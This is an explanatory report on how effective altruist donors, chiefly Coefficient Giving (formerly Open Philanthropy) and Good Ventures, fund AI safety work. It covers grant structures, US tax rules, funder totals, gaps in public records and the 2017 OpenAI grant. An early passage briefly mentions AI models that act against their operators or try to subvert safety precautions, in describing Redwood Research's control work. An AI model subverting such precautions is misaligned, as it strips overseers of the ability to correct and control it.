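# Effective altruist funding of AI safety and the disputes over its openness

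## How a grant for AI safety is made, and how it can influence the recipient

AI safety is the study of how to prevent artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or by acting against the wishes of the people who run them. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. The name also covers the network of donors and charities around the movement. Donors in that network pay for much of the AI safety work done outside AI companies. The largest are a married couple, Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana, and Cari Tuna, a former Wall Street Journal reporter. They give through a foundation, Good Ventures, which relies on the staff of an adviser, Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025.

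AI safety funders pay for many kinds of work, and Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) lists many examples. Percy Liang at Stanford University received support to create Cybench, a test of a model's cybersecurity risks. Redwood Research, a nonprofit, develops precautions meant to hold even when a model tries to subvert them. Think tanks study how to protect the weights of advanced models, which are the numbers that make up a trained system, and other groups run courses for people who want to enter the field. Some recipients produce software and experiments, and others write policy proposals and try to persuade officials.

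Moskovitz and Tuna started with a general search for causes to fund, rather than with AI. In *Our Story*, they recall that most people advised them to follow their passions, which "didn't get us very far". A conversation with Holden Karnofsky, who ran a charity evaluator, did help. He told them about iodine deficiency, a leading cause of intellectual disability that iodised salt easily prevents, and they began to wonder how many other such problems existed. Their adviser came to compare causes by importance (how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply), neglectedness (how little philanthropic money it already attracts) and tractability (how much more money would help).

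People who accepted the theoretical argument that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe rated AI risk highly by these criteria, and Open Philanthropy began funding the field in 2015. Coefficient Giving (2025) adds the economic argument that companies invest too little in safety because the rewards for building more capable systems come quickly and go to them, while the risks are uncertain and distant and fall on others. This is a reason to expect a gap in funding, but it does not settle how large the danger is, which people outside the movement still dispute. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports accusations of alarmism and cult-like behaviour.

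### From donor to grantee

The adviser grew out of GiveWell, the charity evaluator that Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld launched in 2007 to find charities backed by good evidence for donors of all sizes. In 2011 GiveWell set up a research arm, GiveWell Labs, to look at giving opportunities of any form in any sector, and Good Ventures became its partner. An early announcement on Open Philanthropy's website said the two would "act as a single team" where their interests overlapped, while remaining separate legal entities. The partnership took the name Open Philanthropy Project in 2014.

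Three years later, Open Philanthropy left GiveWell. In *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*, Karnofsky (2017) explained that the two projects had different criteria and by then mostly different staff. He also wanted to protect GiveWell's reputation as thorough and fairly uncontroversial from Open Philanthropy's "significantly more debatable work". GiveWell's board approved the separation unanimously in April 2017, though directors with conflicts of interest did not vote, and it took effect on 1 June. Some ties remain, as Tuna sits on GiveWell's board and Hassenfeld sits on Coefficient Giving's (GiveWell 2017, last updated December 2025).

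Open Philanthropy never separated from Good Ventures in the same way. The two are legally distinct, but Open Philanthropy's *Governance*, written before it was renamed Coefficient Giving, says that Tuna and Moskovitz accounted for most of the grantmaking and covered its operating costs. Tuna chairs both organisations. She and Moskovitz also hold two of the four board seats at Coefficient Giving LLC, which employs the grant staff, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) describes the organisation as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures" for most of its history, which seems about right.

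Staff at the LLC investigate an opportunity and recommend it to a donor. If the donor agrees, the money comes from a body that can legally make grants, such as the Good Ventures Foundation, and the LLC's staff handle the payment. People often describe these recommended grants by saying "Open Philanthropy funded the group", which leaves out the donor's power to refuse. Open Philanthropy wrote in October 2025 that it sometimes found outstanding opportunities that Good Ventures chose not to pursue, a difference that mattered more after relations between the two changed in 2024. A rejected applicant may not know which of the two refused.

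On 18 November 2025 Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving. It explained that the old name had signalled openness to many causes and unusual transparency, and that outsiders had come to treat it as a synonym for Good Ventures. The organisation now wanted to serve many donors. It turned its programmes into funds that other philanthropists can join, modelled on a fund against lead poisoning to which twelve partners had committed more than $125 million. Each fund's web page lists the contributors who agree to be named.

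AI safety fits that model less easily than lead poisoning does. Weeks before the renaming, Open Philanthropy had written that in this field it typically advised donors on their independent giving rather than creating central pooled funds. It reasoned that policy groups benefit from identifiable funders who suit their setting, such as European donors for a group that works on European policy, or right-of-centre donors for a right-of-centre group. A donor's identity can therefore affect how officials receive a report, even without influencing its content.

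### Kinds of grant and the bodies that pay them

A grantee may spend general support on any of its charitable work, while a restricted grant pays only for the project described in the agreement. The grantee can therefore use general support for a study that the funder would never have commissioned. General support also makes the funder's effect harder to trace, because nobody can match the grant to a particular piece of work.

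In regranting, a donor gives money to a person or fund that chooses the final recipients. Open Philanthropy's 2022 Regranting Challenge, for example, awarded $150 million to organisations such as the Gates Foundation to distribute in areas they knew better. Regranting spreads the decisions among more people. It also means that an outsider has to trace two payments to find the original donor.

A donor-advised fund can make it harder to trace a grant to its donor. The IRS, the US tax authority, defines such a fund as an account at a public charity, which takes legal control of the money once the donor has contributed it. The donor can still advise where the money goes, and the charity almost always follows the advice. A private foundation must name its grantees in its annual tax return, Form 990-PF, but the charity that hosts a donor-advised fund need not name the donors publicly, and it reports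 its grants in aggregate rather than by account. If a foundation pays into such a fund, its return lists the host charity, not the group that eventually receives the money. Using a donor-advised fund does not prove secrecy, though. Good Ventures' *Our structure and leadership* openly named the Open Philanthropy Project fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation.

The adviser is a limited liability company. According to an article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, this form lets philanthropists avoid the rules that come with tax exemption and keep as much privacy and control as possible. In 2017, Karnofsky said the reason was flexibility. Staff of a private foundation would have faced limits on the time they could spend on investments or on gifts to advocacy groups, and he judged that freedom to be worth more than a tax deduction on operating costs. Outsiders get less information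 because the company does not file the tax forms that nonprofits file, although the nonprofits that pay the grants still do.

US law also sets different lobbying limits for different kinds of recipient (Chung, 2024, *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*). A charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code may do a limited amount of lobbying but may not take part in election campaigns. A "social welfare" organisation under section 501(c)(4) may lobby without limit, and may campaign as long as campaigning is not its main activity. Coefficient Giving can recommend grants from bodies of both kinds. The IRS counts attempts to influence legislation as lobbying, but not attempts to influence the actions of executive, judicial or administrative bodies, so a charity that urges a regulator to require safety tests of AI models is not lobbying in this sense.

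A private foundation may not earmark a grant for lobbying, but its money can still pay for some. The IRS's *General support grants to public charities* describes a charity that tells its funder it does a little lobbying and later spends part of a general support grant on it, which breaks no rule on the foundation's part. With a restricted grant, the foundation may give a project no more in any year than the part of the project's budget that is not for lobbying, according to the IRS's *Specific project grants*. If a project costs $500,000 and $100,000 of that is for lobbying, the foundation can give up to $400,000.

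### Four ways in which funding can shape research or speech

A funder's most visible influence is through the terms of the grant agreement, which can confine the money to one project or forbid certain uses of it. The evidence would be the signed agreement and any letters or conversations that added conditions. To interpret a term, one must know whether the law requires it. The IRS requires a ban on lobbying with a foundation's money only if the grantee, or the organisation for which the foundation earmarks the grant, is not a public charity. For grants to public charities, Alliance for Justice's *Grants and Lobbying* (2024) calls such a ban "unnecessarily restrictive". A lobbying ban can therefore be a legal requirement in a grant to a start-up company but a choice by the funder, or by a cautious lawyer, in a grant to a public charity.

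A funder can influence a field through its choice of grantees, without putting conditions in the grant agreement or changing anyone's mind. If it supports people who already share its view of AI, they can go on saying what they believe, and the field as a whole will still lean toward the funder's view. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a 2026 call for founders to start AI safety initiatives, opens with the statement that "The world is not ready for transformative AI." People who doubt this will probably not apply. This is not improper, since a funder has to choose by some standard, but it makes the independence of each grantee weak evidence that the field is balanced. To show that views affected selection, one would need the rejected applications, which a list of grants leaves out, and a comparison between applicants of similar quality who held different views. Sometimes a funder or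 its adviser supplies part of the evidence, as Open Philanthropy did when it wrote that some conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy "may not be a good fit for Good Ventures".

Grantees may also guess what a funder wants and act on the guess. A researcher might drop a topic, or a director might soften a criticism, without any request from the donor, who may never learn of it and might not have wanted it. Holding back lawful speech or work for fear of losing something is usually called a chilling effect. It is hard to document because the evidence is largely things that nobody wrote. Strong evidence would be a draft with a passage cut and a message from the time explaining the cut, or accounts from several people of what they each withheld and why. A general remark that everyone is afraid of the funder is much weaker evidence. Open criticism of a funder by its grantees is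 evidence against a general silence, though the grantees who speak up may be the ones with other income. By Open Philanthropy's own account, many of its top grantees wanted only a minority of their money to come from a single source such as Good Ventures. Grantees who feared pressure would want this, but so would grantees who worried only about their reputation or a sudden loss of funding.

Finally, a funder can withdraw money or decline to renew a grant. How much this harms the recipient depends on what other funding is available. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it and Good Ventures supplied "a concentrated share" of philanthropic money for AI safety, so a group that lost their support had few other funders to approach. To show that a funder withdrew money because of what a grantee said, one would want the dates of the statement and the decision, the reasons the funder recorded at the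 time, and evidence of whether similar groups that stayed quiet kept their funding. Without that comparison, one can't rule out that a grant ended after public criticism because the funder's priorities had changed. Other grantees see only that the grant ended after the criticism, which may make them more careful whatever the reason was.

### Four meanings of "transparency"

People who call a funder opaque may mean any of four things. The simplest is that it doesn't publish who received its grants, how much they received and when. Coefficient Giving's July 2026 *Privacy Policy* says that its funds publish "many grants", with exceptions where publication could create safety risks, for instance for people who work in sensitive political settings. The organisation no longer has a central database, and each fund shows its own featured grants instead. Manifund has tried to fill the gap with *Trace*,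 which gathers AI safety grants from public sources into one database, but it can include only grants that somebody has already made public.

Publishing the reasons for grants demands more of a funder than publishing names and sums. In 2017 Karnofsky promised write-ups of many grants, including "our reasoning and reservations", and notes from conversations with experts. By the time of its renaming, Coefficient Giving was writing that this "radical transparency didn't scale well". Readers who have only names and sums cannot check whether a funder applied the same standard when selecting among groups with different views.

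Another complaint concerns conflicts of interest, which are financial or personal ties that could bias a decision. Disclosing a tie lets outsiders discount the decision but does not remove the tie. GiveWell's board went further in 2017, when directors with conflicts took no part in the vote on the separation. GiveWell also reports that Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving may supply no more than 20 percent of its operating budget, which limits its dependence on them.

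The last meaning is notice, which is telling people about a limit or a change of policy early enough for them to act on it. Suppose a researcher plans to leave a job and found a group in an area that the largest donor has quietly decided to avoid. A perfect list of past grants would not help and might mislead, since it would show money going to such groups. Before resigning, the researcher needs a plain statement of what the donor will not fund. Such statements are hard to keep accurate. When Open Philanthropy told prospective donors about work outside Good Ventures' scope, it gave only one example, conservative groups, and said that the contours had "gradually shifted over time".

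## Who pays for AI safety work, and what the public records leave out

Coefficient Giving recommends more money for AI safety than all other known funders combined. The margin is hard to determine because most of the others publish little and Coefficient Giving has issued several totals that don't match. The best overview is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest last updated on 1 November 2026. Manifund runs a website where people publicly post funding proposals and donors choose which to support. It is one of the smaller funders in its own table and seeks donations, so it has some stake in how the field looks. However, Manifund footnotes the source of nearly every sum and warns that many are best guesses.

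| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million, 232 grants | $1 billion | 2025: Manifund's sum of two public grant lists. 2026: the funder's own projection |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million | Manifund's estimate, from "more than $130 million" in grants under preparation in June |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | 2025: a staff member's post. 2026: a target in hiring material that Longview later removed |
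| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | 2025: a page on the Effective Altruism Forum. 2026: the upper limit the funder gave |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million | A job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million, 88 grants | $64 million | Published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | not yet running | $45 million | Its own forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15 million | $40 million | 2025: Manifund's estimate. 2026: private communications |
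| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million, 27 grants | $20 million | 2025: the funder's announcements. 2026: Manifund's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | almost none | $11 million | Running totals on its website, extended to a full year |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | about $10 million | Manifund's estimate, from a pledge of €50 million over three to seven years |
| Manifund | $6 million, 144 projects | $8 million | Its own data, extended to a full year |
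| Transformative AI Fund, formerly the Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2 million, 20 grants | $4 million | 2025: public grants database. 2026: roughly what the old fund had left when it closed |

Longview advises wealthy donors and runs its own funds. Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit that gives to animal welfare and democracy as well as AI safety. Astralis pools money from more than a dozen donors and takes none from the major AI companies or their employees. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has funded the Survival and Flourishing Fund since 2019. The fund divides the money using the S-process, which combines several evaluators' judgements into one set of grants. Lightcone Commons uses a similar method. The Tactical Opportunities Fund has the equivalent of about one full-time employee. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, mostly supports academics. The OpenAI Foundation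 owns a large stake in OpenAI and has promised far more money than it has publicly disclosed in grants.

By these figures, Coefficient Giving supplied about 72 percent of the money in 2025 and will supply about 54 percent in 2026. The drop depends heavily on the OpenAI Foundation's estimated $250 million, without which Coefficient Giving's 2026 share would be 62 percent. The foundation's grants fall under "AI resilience", which also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people, and by November the foundation had still not published a list of recipients.

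Some of the other 2026 figures are uncertain too. Macroscopic's $100 million is a maximum for all its causes combined, so the AI portion must be smaller unless the other causes get nothing. Longview now says only that it expects 2026 to be "substantially bigger" than 2025. Astralis publishes no totals on its own site. In its advertisement, it reported more than $60 million "mobilized" by August, which may mean raised rather than granted.

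Coefficient Giving's share is also a poor measure of how much depends on Moskovitz and Tuna. In 2026 Moskovitz became the Survival and Flourishing Fund's second funder, and he is paying $29.03 million of the $63.13 million it recommended in its main round. Tallinn's part, $34.10 million, is close to what the fund recommended in all of 2025, so nearly all of the growth came from Moskovitz. He also pledged about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons. Coefficient Giving, meanwhile, directs some money from other donors. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, reported in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that donors other than Good Ventures supplied more than $200 million of the roughly $1 billion it directed in 2025 across all causes. He did not say how much of that went to AI.

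### Three totals for one year

Manifund calculated its 2025 total of $409 million by adding up the grants listed on the web pages of two Coefficient Giving funds, Navigating Transformative AI ($324.3 million) and GCR Opportunities ($85 million). GCR stands for global catastrophic risks, so some of the second fund's grants may concern dangers other than AI.

Coefficient Giving's September 2026 post *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives a different total for the year, $351 million for "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding" (fieldbuilding means training and recruiting people). That is more than the grants on the Navigating Transformative AI list add up to, so either the list omits some grants or the two figures cover different things. The description doesn't mention policy work, and if the $351 million excludes policy grants, the gap is even larger.

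The lists also change after publication. In the last two weeks of September 2026, the GCR Opportunities total for 2025 fell from $97 million to $85 million. Manifund infers that staff re-date or reclassify existing grants as well as adding new ones. Citations of a 2025 total therefore need an access date.

All the figures show that giving has grown very fast. By the September post's measure, the organisation committed $168 million in 2024 and was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. As late as March, Berger had written that AI giving might not "increase dramatically in 2026", because staff might spend their time helping to create new organisations instead. According to the September post, giving accelerated because the organisation believes transformative AI could arrive within a few years, and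 because it expects a wave of new donors and thinks existing groups should be ready for them.

### What the money buys

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Resolution works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, and wants to use AI to speed up the mathematical side of that research. News of the grant usually gives the sum as $160 million. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* divides this into a base of $108 million and a further $52 million, about a third of the total, that depends on how well Resolution recruits and how much computing it needs.

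Much of the money will pay for researchers and computing. Resolution intends to pay well above nonprofit and university salaries, though it can't match the shares that leading AI companies offer. It will also regrant a small part of its base funding to researchers elsewhere and to shared services that it uses. Coefficient Giving is its only initial funder, but Resolution hopes to find a mix of donors once it has results to show.

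Redwood Research is to receive more than $70 million over two years to expand its technical work. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, is to receive $68 million over three years, more than double what it got in the previous four years. Coefficient Giving also approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It approved that grant 12 days after the first conversation. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the lead investigator. This probably makes staff much more productive, but it also leaves fewer people who could explain a decision later.

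Technical grants were already large before this expansion. In September 2025, Open Philanthropy recommended $28,675,000 over three years to FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, according to a copy of the database entry at Longterm Wiki (2026). The grant was meant to enlarge FAR.AI's technical research team. By Berger's account, technical safety grants as a whole rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, with more than 200 separate grants in 2025.

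The best itemised source on funding for policy work is an old tax return, Good Ventures' *Form 990-PF* for the year to June 2023. It lists $17.9 million for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which supplies policymakers with data on AI and semiconductors, and about $9.2 million for the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does technical research and advocacy. It also lists four general support payments to the RAND Corporation, a large research institute, totalling about $26.7 million. RAND works on many subjects, so the return doesn't show how much of that money went to AI.

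Training is cheaper per person, at least to begin with. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student-run summer project that grew into MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. Its first cohort had five fellows, and it now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each. In 2025 BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, received three-year funding of $25.6 million. In September 2026 it took over Coefficient Giving's grant programme for people who want to change careers. The programme has the same kind of applicants as before, but BlueDot now chooses among them and keeps the records.

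### The same donors' giving to global health

Moskovitz and Tuna have committed at least as much to global health as to AI. In December 2025 Coefficient Giving set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026. It raised that to $1 billion in July 2026 (Coefficient Giving, *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). On 30 November it added $1.5 billion for GiveWell's main work in 2027 and $2 billion for malaria over two years (Reid, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, 2026). Its commitment for 2026 to 2028 is now $4.5 billion.

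The two causes are roughly level in 2026, at about $1 billion each. But the AI figure is a one-year projection, while the money for GiveWell's recommendations has a published schedule through 2028. Grants also lag behind commitments. By the end of November, Coefficient Giving had funded 30 GiveWell recommendations in 2026 for about $373 million, a little over a third of the year's allocation. Its largest grant is also in global health. In August it provided $212 million for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and GiveWell added $64 million.

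Before 2025 both programmes were much smaller. The OECD's *Development Co‑operation Profiles* put Good Ventures' giving for development at $203.4 million in 2024, compared with Open Philanthropy's $168 million for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding. The two sums come from different methods, so the comparison is only rough.

Outsiders can test the reasoning behind health grants. Reid mentions $10 million for contraceptives and other reproductive health supplies, which GiveWell expects to provide about 920,000 couple-years of protection that people would otherwise have lacked, and which it rates as roughly 19 times as cost-effective as its benchmark. A sceptic can look up the calculation and dispute the inputs. It would be unfair to demand the same of the Resolution grant, because nobody can count deaths averted by alignment research. Still, a reader who doubts that grant has very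 little to dispute beyond a general case for urgency.

### Following the FAR.AI grant through the records

Anyone trying to confirm that FAR.AI received its $28,675,000 can start with Coefficient Giving's grant lists. According to *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, each fund's page lists "the vast majority" of the grants that the fund has ever made. The entry for FAR.AI describes the money as a grant that Open Philanthropy recommended, so another body must have paid it. Since mid-2025, Coefficient Giving has not produced a separate summary page for most grants, so the list entry is the main public description.

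FAR.AI published its own account, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, in January 2026. It thanked "a diverse group of leading organizations" for commitments made during 2025 and named five, including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but gave only a combined figure of "over $30 million". If the total was close to $30 million, the grant from Coefficient Giving made up about 95 percent of it. Someone who read only the announcement would probably assume a more even split. The five also include the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and Good Ventures had paid for much of that centre's work. This doesn't show that Good Ventures' money reached FAR.AI through the centre, but it does make the five funders less independent of each other than they look.

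Good Ventures' tax returns could eventually confirm that it paid the grant. The latest return on ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* page covers the year to June 2024, too early to include a grant from September 2025. A three-year grant may also be paid in instalments across several returns, so a search for the exact sum could fail even if the grant was paid as planned.

Tax returns can add detail to funders' own grant lists. Open Philanthropy's database listed a general support grant of about $4.0 million to the Center for AI Safety in April 2023. Good Ventures' return for the year to June 2023 lists a general support payment of $4,025,729 to the same organisation, which fits the database entry, and another of $5,160,000. For each payment, the return gives the recipient's name and address, the amount and a purpose of a few words, but no reasons or exact date. Coefficient Giving sometimes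 groups similar grants into one entry in its own lists, whereas the return names individual students and gives the size of each scholarship.

Annual totals won't match in any case, because a foundation can promise money in one year and pay it in another. That year, Good Ventures recorded $369.4 million in grants but paid out $320.9 million.

The last source is Trace, Manifund's grants database, which by November 2026 covered $3.5 billion, more than 4,900 grants and more than 800 funders. It is very useful for finding all the known grants to one group, but it can't independently confirm the FAR.AI grant, because Manifund fills it largely by copying funders' own lists. Its totals also need care, because Trace includes some animal welfare grants from those lists and Manifund fills gaps with estimates, which it marks. For the Tactical Opportunities Fund, Trace has $47 million over the fund's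 lifetime but itemises only 9 percent of it. The fund itself says only that it has raised more than $30 million.

### Where the trail ends

Some grants are missing from the lists. In November 2026 Manifund could not find the Resolution grant in Coefficient Giving's public data, although the funder and the recipient had both announced it months earlier. The Redwood grant and the one for Tsimerman's institute were missing too. The three grants total at least $240 million, about as much as all 75 grants then on the Navigating Transformative AI list for 2026. The listed total for the year so far was also less than the $352 million that Coefficient Giving said it had committed in August.

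The missing entries are probably late rather than concealed, since the organisation advertised all three grants itself. Coefficient Giving says it typically publishes an entry within a few months and sometimes waits for the grantee's announcement. It also says that in "rare cases" it permanently omits a grant to protect the grantee's safety or effectiveness. An outsider can't tell a late entry from a permanent omission, and nobody publishes a count of the omissions. Because the funder is growing fast, even a delay of a few months leaves a lot of money out of the public records.

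Other grants don't appear on the Good Ventures return because another legal body pays them. InfluenceWatch, a watchdog site critical of many large donors, lists an Open Philanthropy Project Fund and an Open Philanthropy Action Fund alongside the main organisation, and says that most grants up to September 2020 went through the Project Fund. If that is right, a grant's absence from the foundation's return is very little evidence that it wasn't made. Advocacy grants are the most likely to be missing. On its return for the year to June 2023, Good Ventures answered "No" when asked whether it had tried to influence legislation. That answer doesn't cover what its donors supported through other bodies, which can do things a private foundation may not.

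People often suspect that funders give through donor-advised funds. Good Ventures stated in the same tax return that it had made no payment that year to a donor-advised fund over which it or its insiders had advisory rights. This statement covers only one foundation for one year, and leaves out Moskovitz and Tuna's personal giving and all gifts from other donors. In October 2025, Open Philanthropy was advising more than 20 individuals who gave significant amounts to AI safety. Their gifts from personal accounts or donor-advised funds may not appear under their names in any public list.

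A grantee's name also doesn't always show what a payment was for. In the year to June 2023, Good Ventures' only payment to Redwood Research was $3 million to run a shared office for people working on "the long-run future of humanity", not to do technical research. Epoch AI isn't listed in that return because the $1.96 million for its work went to Rethink Priorities, the organisation that then housed it. Small projects often use a host like this until they can register as charities. Adding up payments by recipient therefore credits hosts with money meant for the projects they house.

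Regranting causes the opposite problem, where the same money appears twice. That year Good Ventures made four payments, about $5.9 million in all, for the Long-Term Future Fund and its sister fund for effective altruist groups. The Long-Term Future Fund then made its own grants, so a total that includes both the payments and those grants counts some dollars twice. The error is hard to correct because the return doesn't divide the four payments between the two funds. Manifund accepts some overlap in its table for this reason, citing Coefficient Giving's support for BlueDot and grants that the Tactical Opportunities Fund makes through Manifund's own site.

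When funders pool their money, it is hard to tell how much of an award came from each. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, runs an Alignment Project with £27 million for research and 60 initial awards. Its backers include Schmidt Sciences, the Tactical Opportunities Fund, Anthropic and OpenAI. No published figure shows how much each gave, so a researcher with one of these awards could not work out how much of it came from an AI company.

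Investments are a newer complication. In October 2026 Coefficient Giving said that it and Good Ventures would by default give the Against Malaria Foundation all their shares in the for-profit AI companies they invest in, so that they have no financial interest in companies their policy grants might affect. This seems a sensible way to handle the conflict of interest, but it also means money invested in an AI safety company could appear in the records as a gift to a malaria charity.

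### Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund

Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund have both specialised in small, early grants, but they have handled disclosure very differently. On Manifund, applicants post their proposals publicly, and anyone can see which projects received money. Some of the money goes through regrantors, who each have a budget and decide alone how to spend it. When Manifund announced ten regrantors for 2025, it also listed their employers, which included Google DeepMind and Apollo Research, a third-party evaluator of AI models. Readers can therefore check whether a regrantor's job might have affected a grant.

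This openness takes Manifund little work because applicants do most of the writing. But a group that works in a hostile country or on a sensitive security problem would have good reason to apply elsewhere. The openness also covers very little money, since Manifund's $6 million in 2025 was about 1.5 percent of Coefficient Giving's public total.

Small grants can still matter a great deal when larger funders follow. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* reports that four regrantors gave $143,000 in August 2023 to start Timaeus, a research group that later merged with Resolution. Manifund calculates that if the gift had been a stake in a company, it would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund has spent on regranting since 2023. This is good evidence that its regrantors spotted a promising group early. The 53-fold figure is less convincing, since a later grant measures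 what one funder was willing to pay for future work, and Manifund picked this example because it turned out well.

The Long-Term Future Fund began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and through 2024 it gave about $5–6 million a year. Its managers used to publish reports explaining why they made each grant. Then EA Funds, which runs the fund, launched a public database that lists each grant's recipient, amount and a short project summary. EA Funds still thought the reports "excellent" but said they took too much time. Open Philanthropy gave up most of its write-ups for a similar reason.

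The fund's last written report covers May 2023 to March 2024, but the grants database has entries up to the second quarter of 2026. Earlier versions of Manifund's bulletin were too harsh in saying that the fund had posted no grant updates since early 2024, and Manifund has since narrowed the claim. The database lists 700 grants worth $30.6 million, while EA Funds' own payout chart shows 823 worth $35.5 million, so about one grant in seven is missing from the database. For 2025 both sources show 20 grants worth $1,156,340, which suggests that the fund's decline that year was real and not a result of missing entries.

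EA Funds closed the fund in August 2026. The outgoing managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and policy-related projects. About $2.8 million of the remaining money was to go to existing applicants, mostly through the first round of Lightcone Commons, whose results were still unpublished on 1 November. Another $0.9 million or so was used to start the Transformative AI Fund. EA Funds argued at the launch that taking applications from anyone "finds projects nobody thought to ask for", which is a fair point against funders who rely on their own searches. By November the public database listed no grants from the new fund, but EA Funds had not yet posted that quarter's grants for any of its funds. It has promised a first quarterly report before the end of the year.

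## The 2017 grant to OpenAI and Open Philanthropy's retreat from publishing its reasons

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit research laboratory in its second year. It explained the decision at length on its website, in *OpenAI — General Support* (2017). Most of what outsiders know about the grant, and much of what critics have used against it, comes from that page.

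### What Open Philanthropy expected from the grant

The grant provided $10 million a year for three years in general support. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy took no shares in return. It expected "the primary benefits" to come from the partnership rather than from the work the money funded. OpenAI had originally asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with this proposal.

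Open Philanthropy argued that if transformative AI arrived within about twenty years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than any group that worked only on reducing risk. Very few organisations outside universities and government were openly trying to build transformative AI, did leading research and employed top researchers. Open Philanthropy thought that OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, best fitted this description. Because plans for events more than ten years away seldom hold up, it considered a close relationship with OpenAI more useful than any single line of research. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to push for alignment research and for analysis of future policy problems.

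Open Philanthropy also discussed a disagreement with OpenAI, which at its launch had stressed spreading AI as widely as possible. Open Philanthropy thought it might be necessary to keep some breakthroughs secret. OpenAI had since written that it expected to keep some technologies private for safety reasons, and Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear difference between their views. Open Philanthropy expected the size of the grant to surprise readers and gave several reasons for it, but added that it would be "prohibitively difficult" to communicate its full thinking.

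Two sentences near the end of the grant write-up disclose that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

Few funders would have disclosed these ties, but Open Philanthropy did not explain how it had handled them. It had chosen OpenAI and DeepMind "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors", and had also discussed the grant with those advisers. Readers could not tell whether Amodei and Christiano were among the advisers it asked about their own employer, or whether Karnofsky had stepped back from any part of the decision.

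### The objections and the replies

The writer Ben Hoffman published two critical essays that year. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argued that OpenAI could do harm whether or not its research led toward superintelligent AI. If it did, DeepMind would no longer have the comfortable lead that had given it time to check its work, and each might skip precautions for fear that the other would finish first. OpenAI's habit of publishing its results would also help less careful groups catch up. If the research led nowhere near superintelligence, which Hoffman thought more likely, OpenAI was drawing money, talent and attention away from people working on the long-term problem. The grant was larger than Open Philanthropy's recent grants to four such groups combined, and it would take up much of Karnofsky's time.

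Open Philanthropy replied to the second worry on its page, arguing that safety research would gain legitimacy, and safety researchers better careers, if a leading laboratory took the subject seriously. It said much less about the first. It wrote that general support for OpenAI would probably be beneficial in itself, but did not discuss whether $30 million might speed up a developer of the technology it feared.

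Hoffman's other essay, *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017), was about what the money bought. The grant was only 3 percent of the roughly $1 billion in funding that OpenAI's founders had announced. Hoffman reasoned that OpenAI was unlikely to have wanted such a small sum for its own sake, and that its real gain was Open Philanthropy's endorsement as a safety project. Commenters objected that an organisation with famous founders and all the talent it wanted did not need the endorsement. One added that the $1 billion was only pledged, so $30 million might be a much larger share of what OpenAI could actually spend. Hoffman replied that in that case his earlier objection applied, because the grant would substantially enlarge an organisation that increased the risk.

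The commenter was right about the money. By OpenAI's account, which Fortune (2024) reported, the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Elon Musk, one of its founders, and more than $90 million from all other donors. If OpenAI received the full $30 million, that was about a fifth of the total. This removes the main premise of Hoffman's theory about endorsement but strengthens his worry about acceleration.

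Moskovitz answered that worry years later in an online discussion. He thought critics were wrong to imagine that OpenAI might never have existed without the grant. After rereading messages from 2016 and talking to Karnofsky, he believed that without it OpenAI would most likely have raised its next round of money sooner, and so created its for-profit company sooner, or received more from its first donors. He hoped that taking part had even slowed things down. He also recalled that Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, had offered the seat as a friendly invitation rather than as something to sell.

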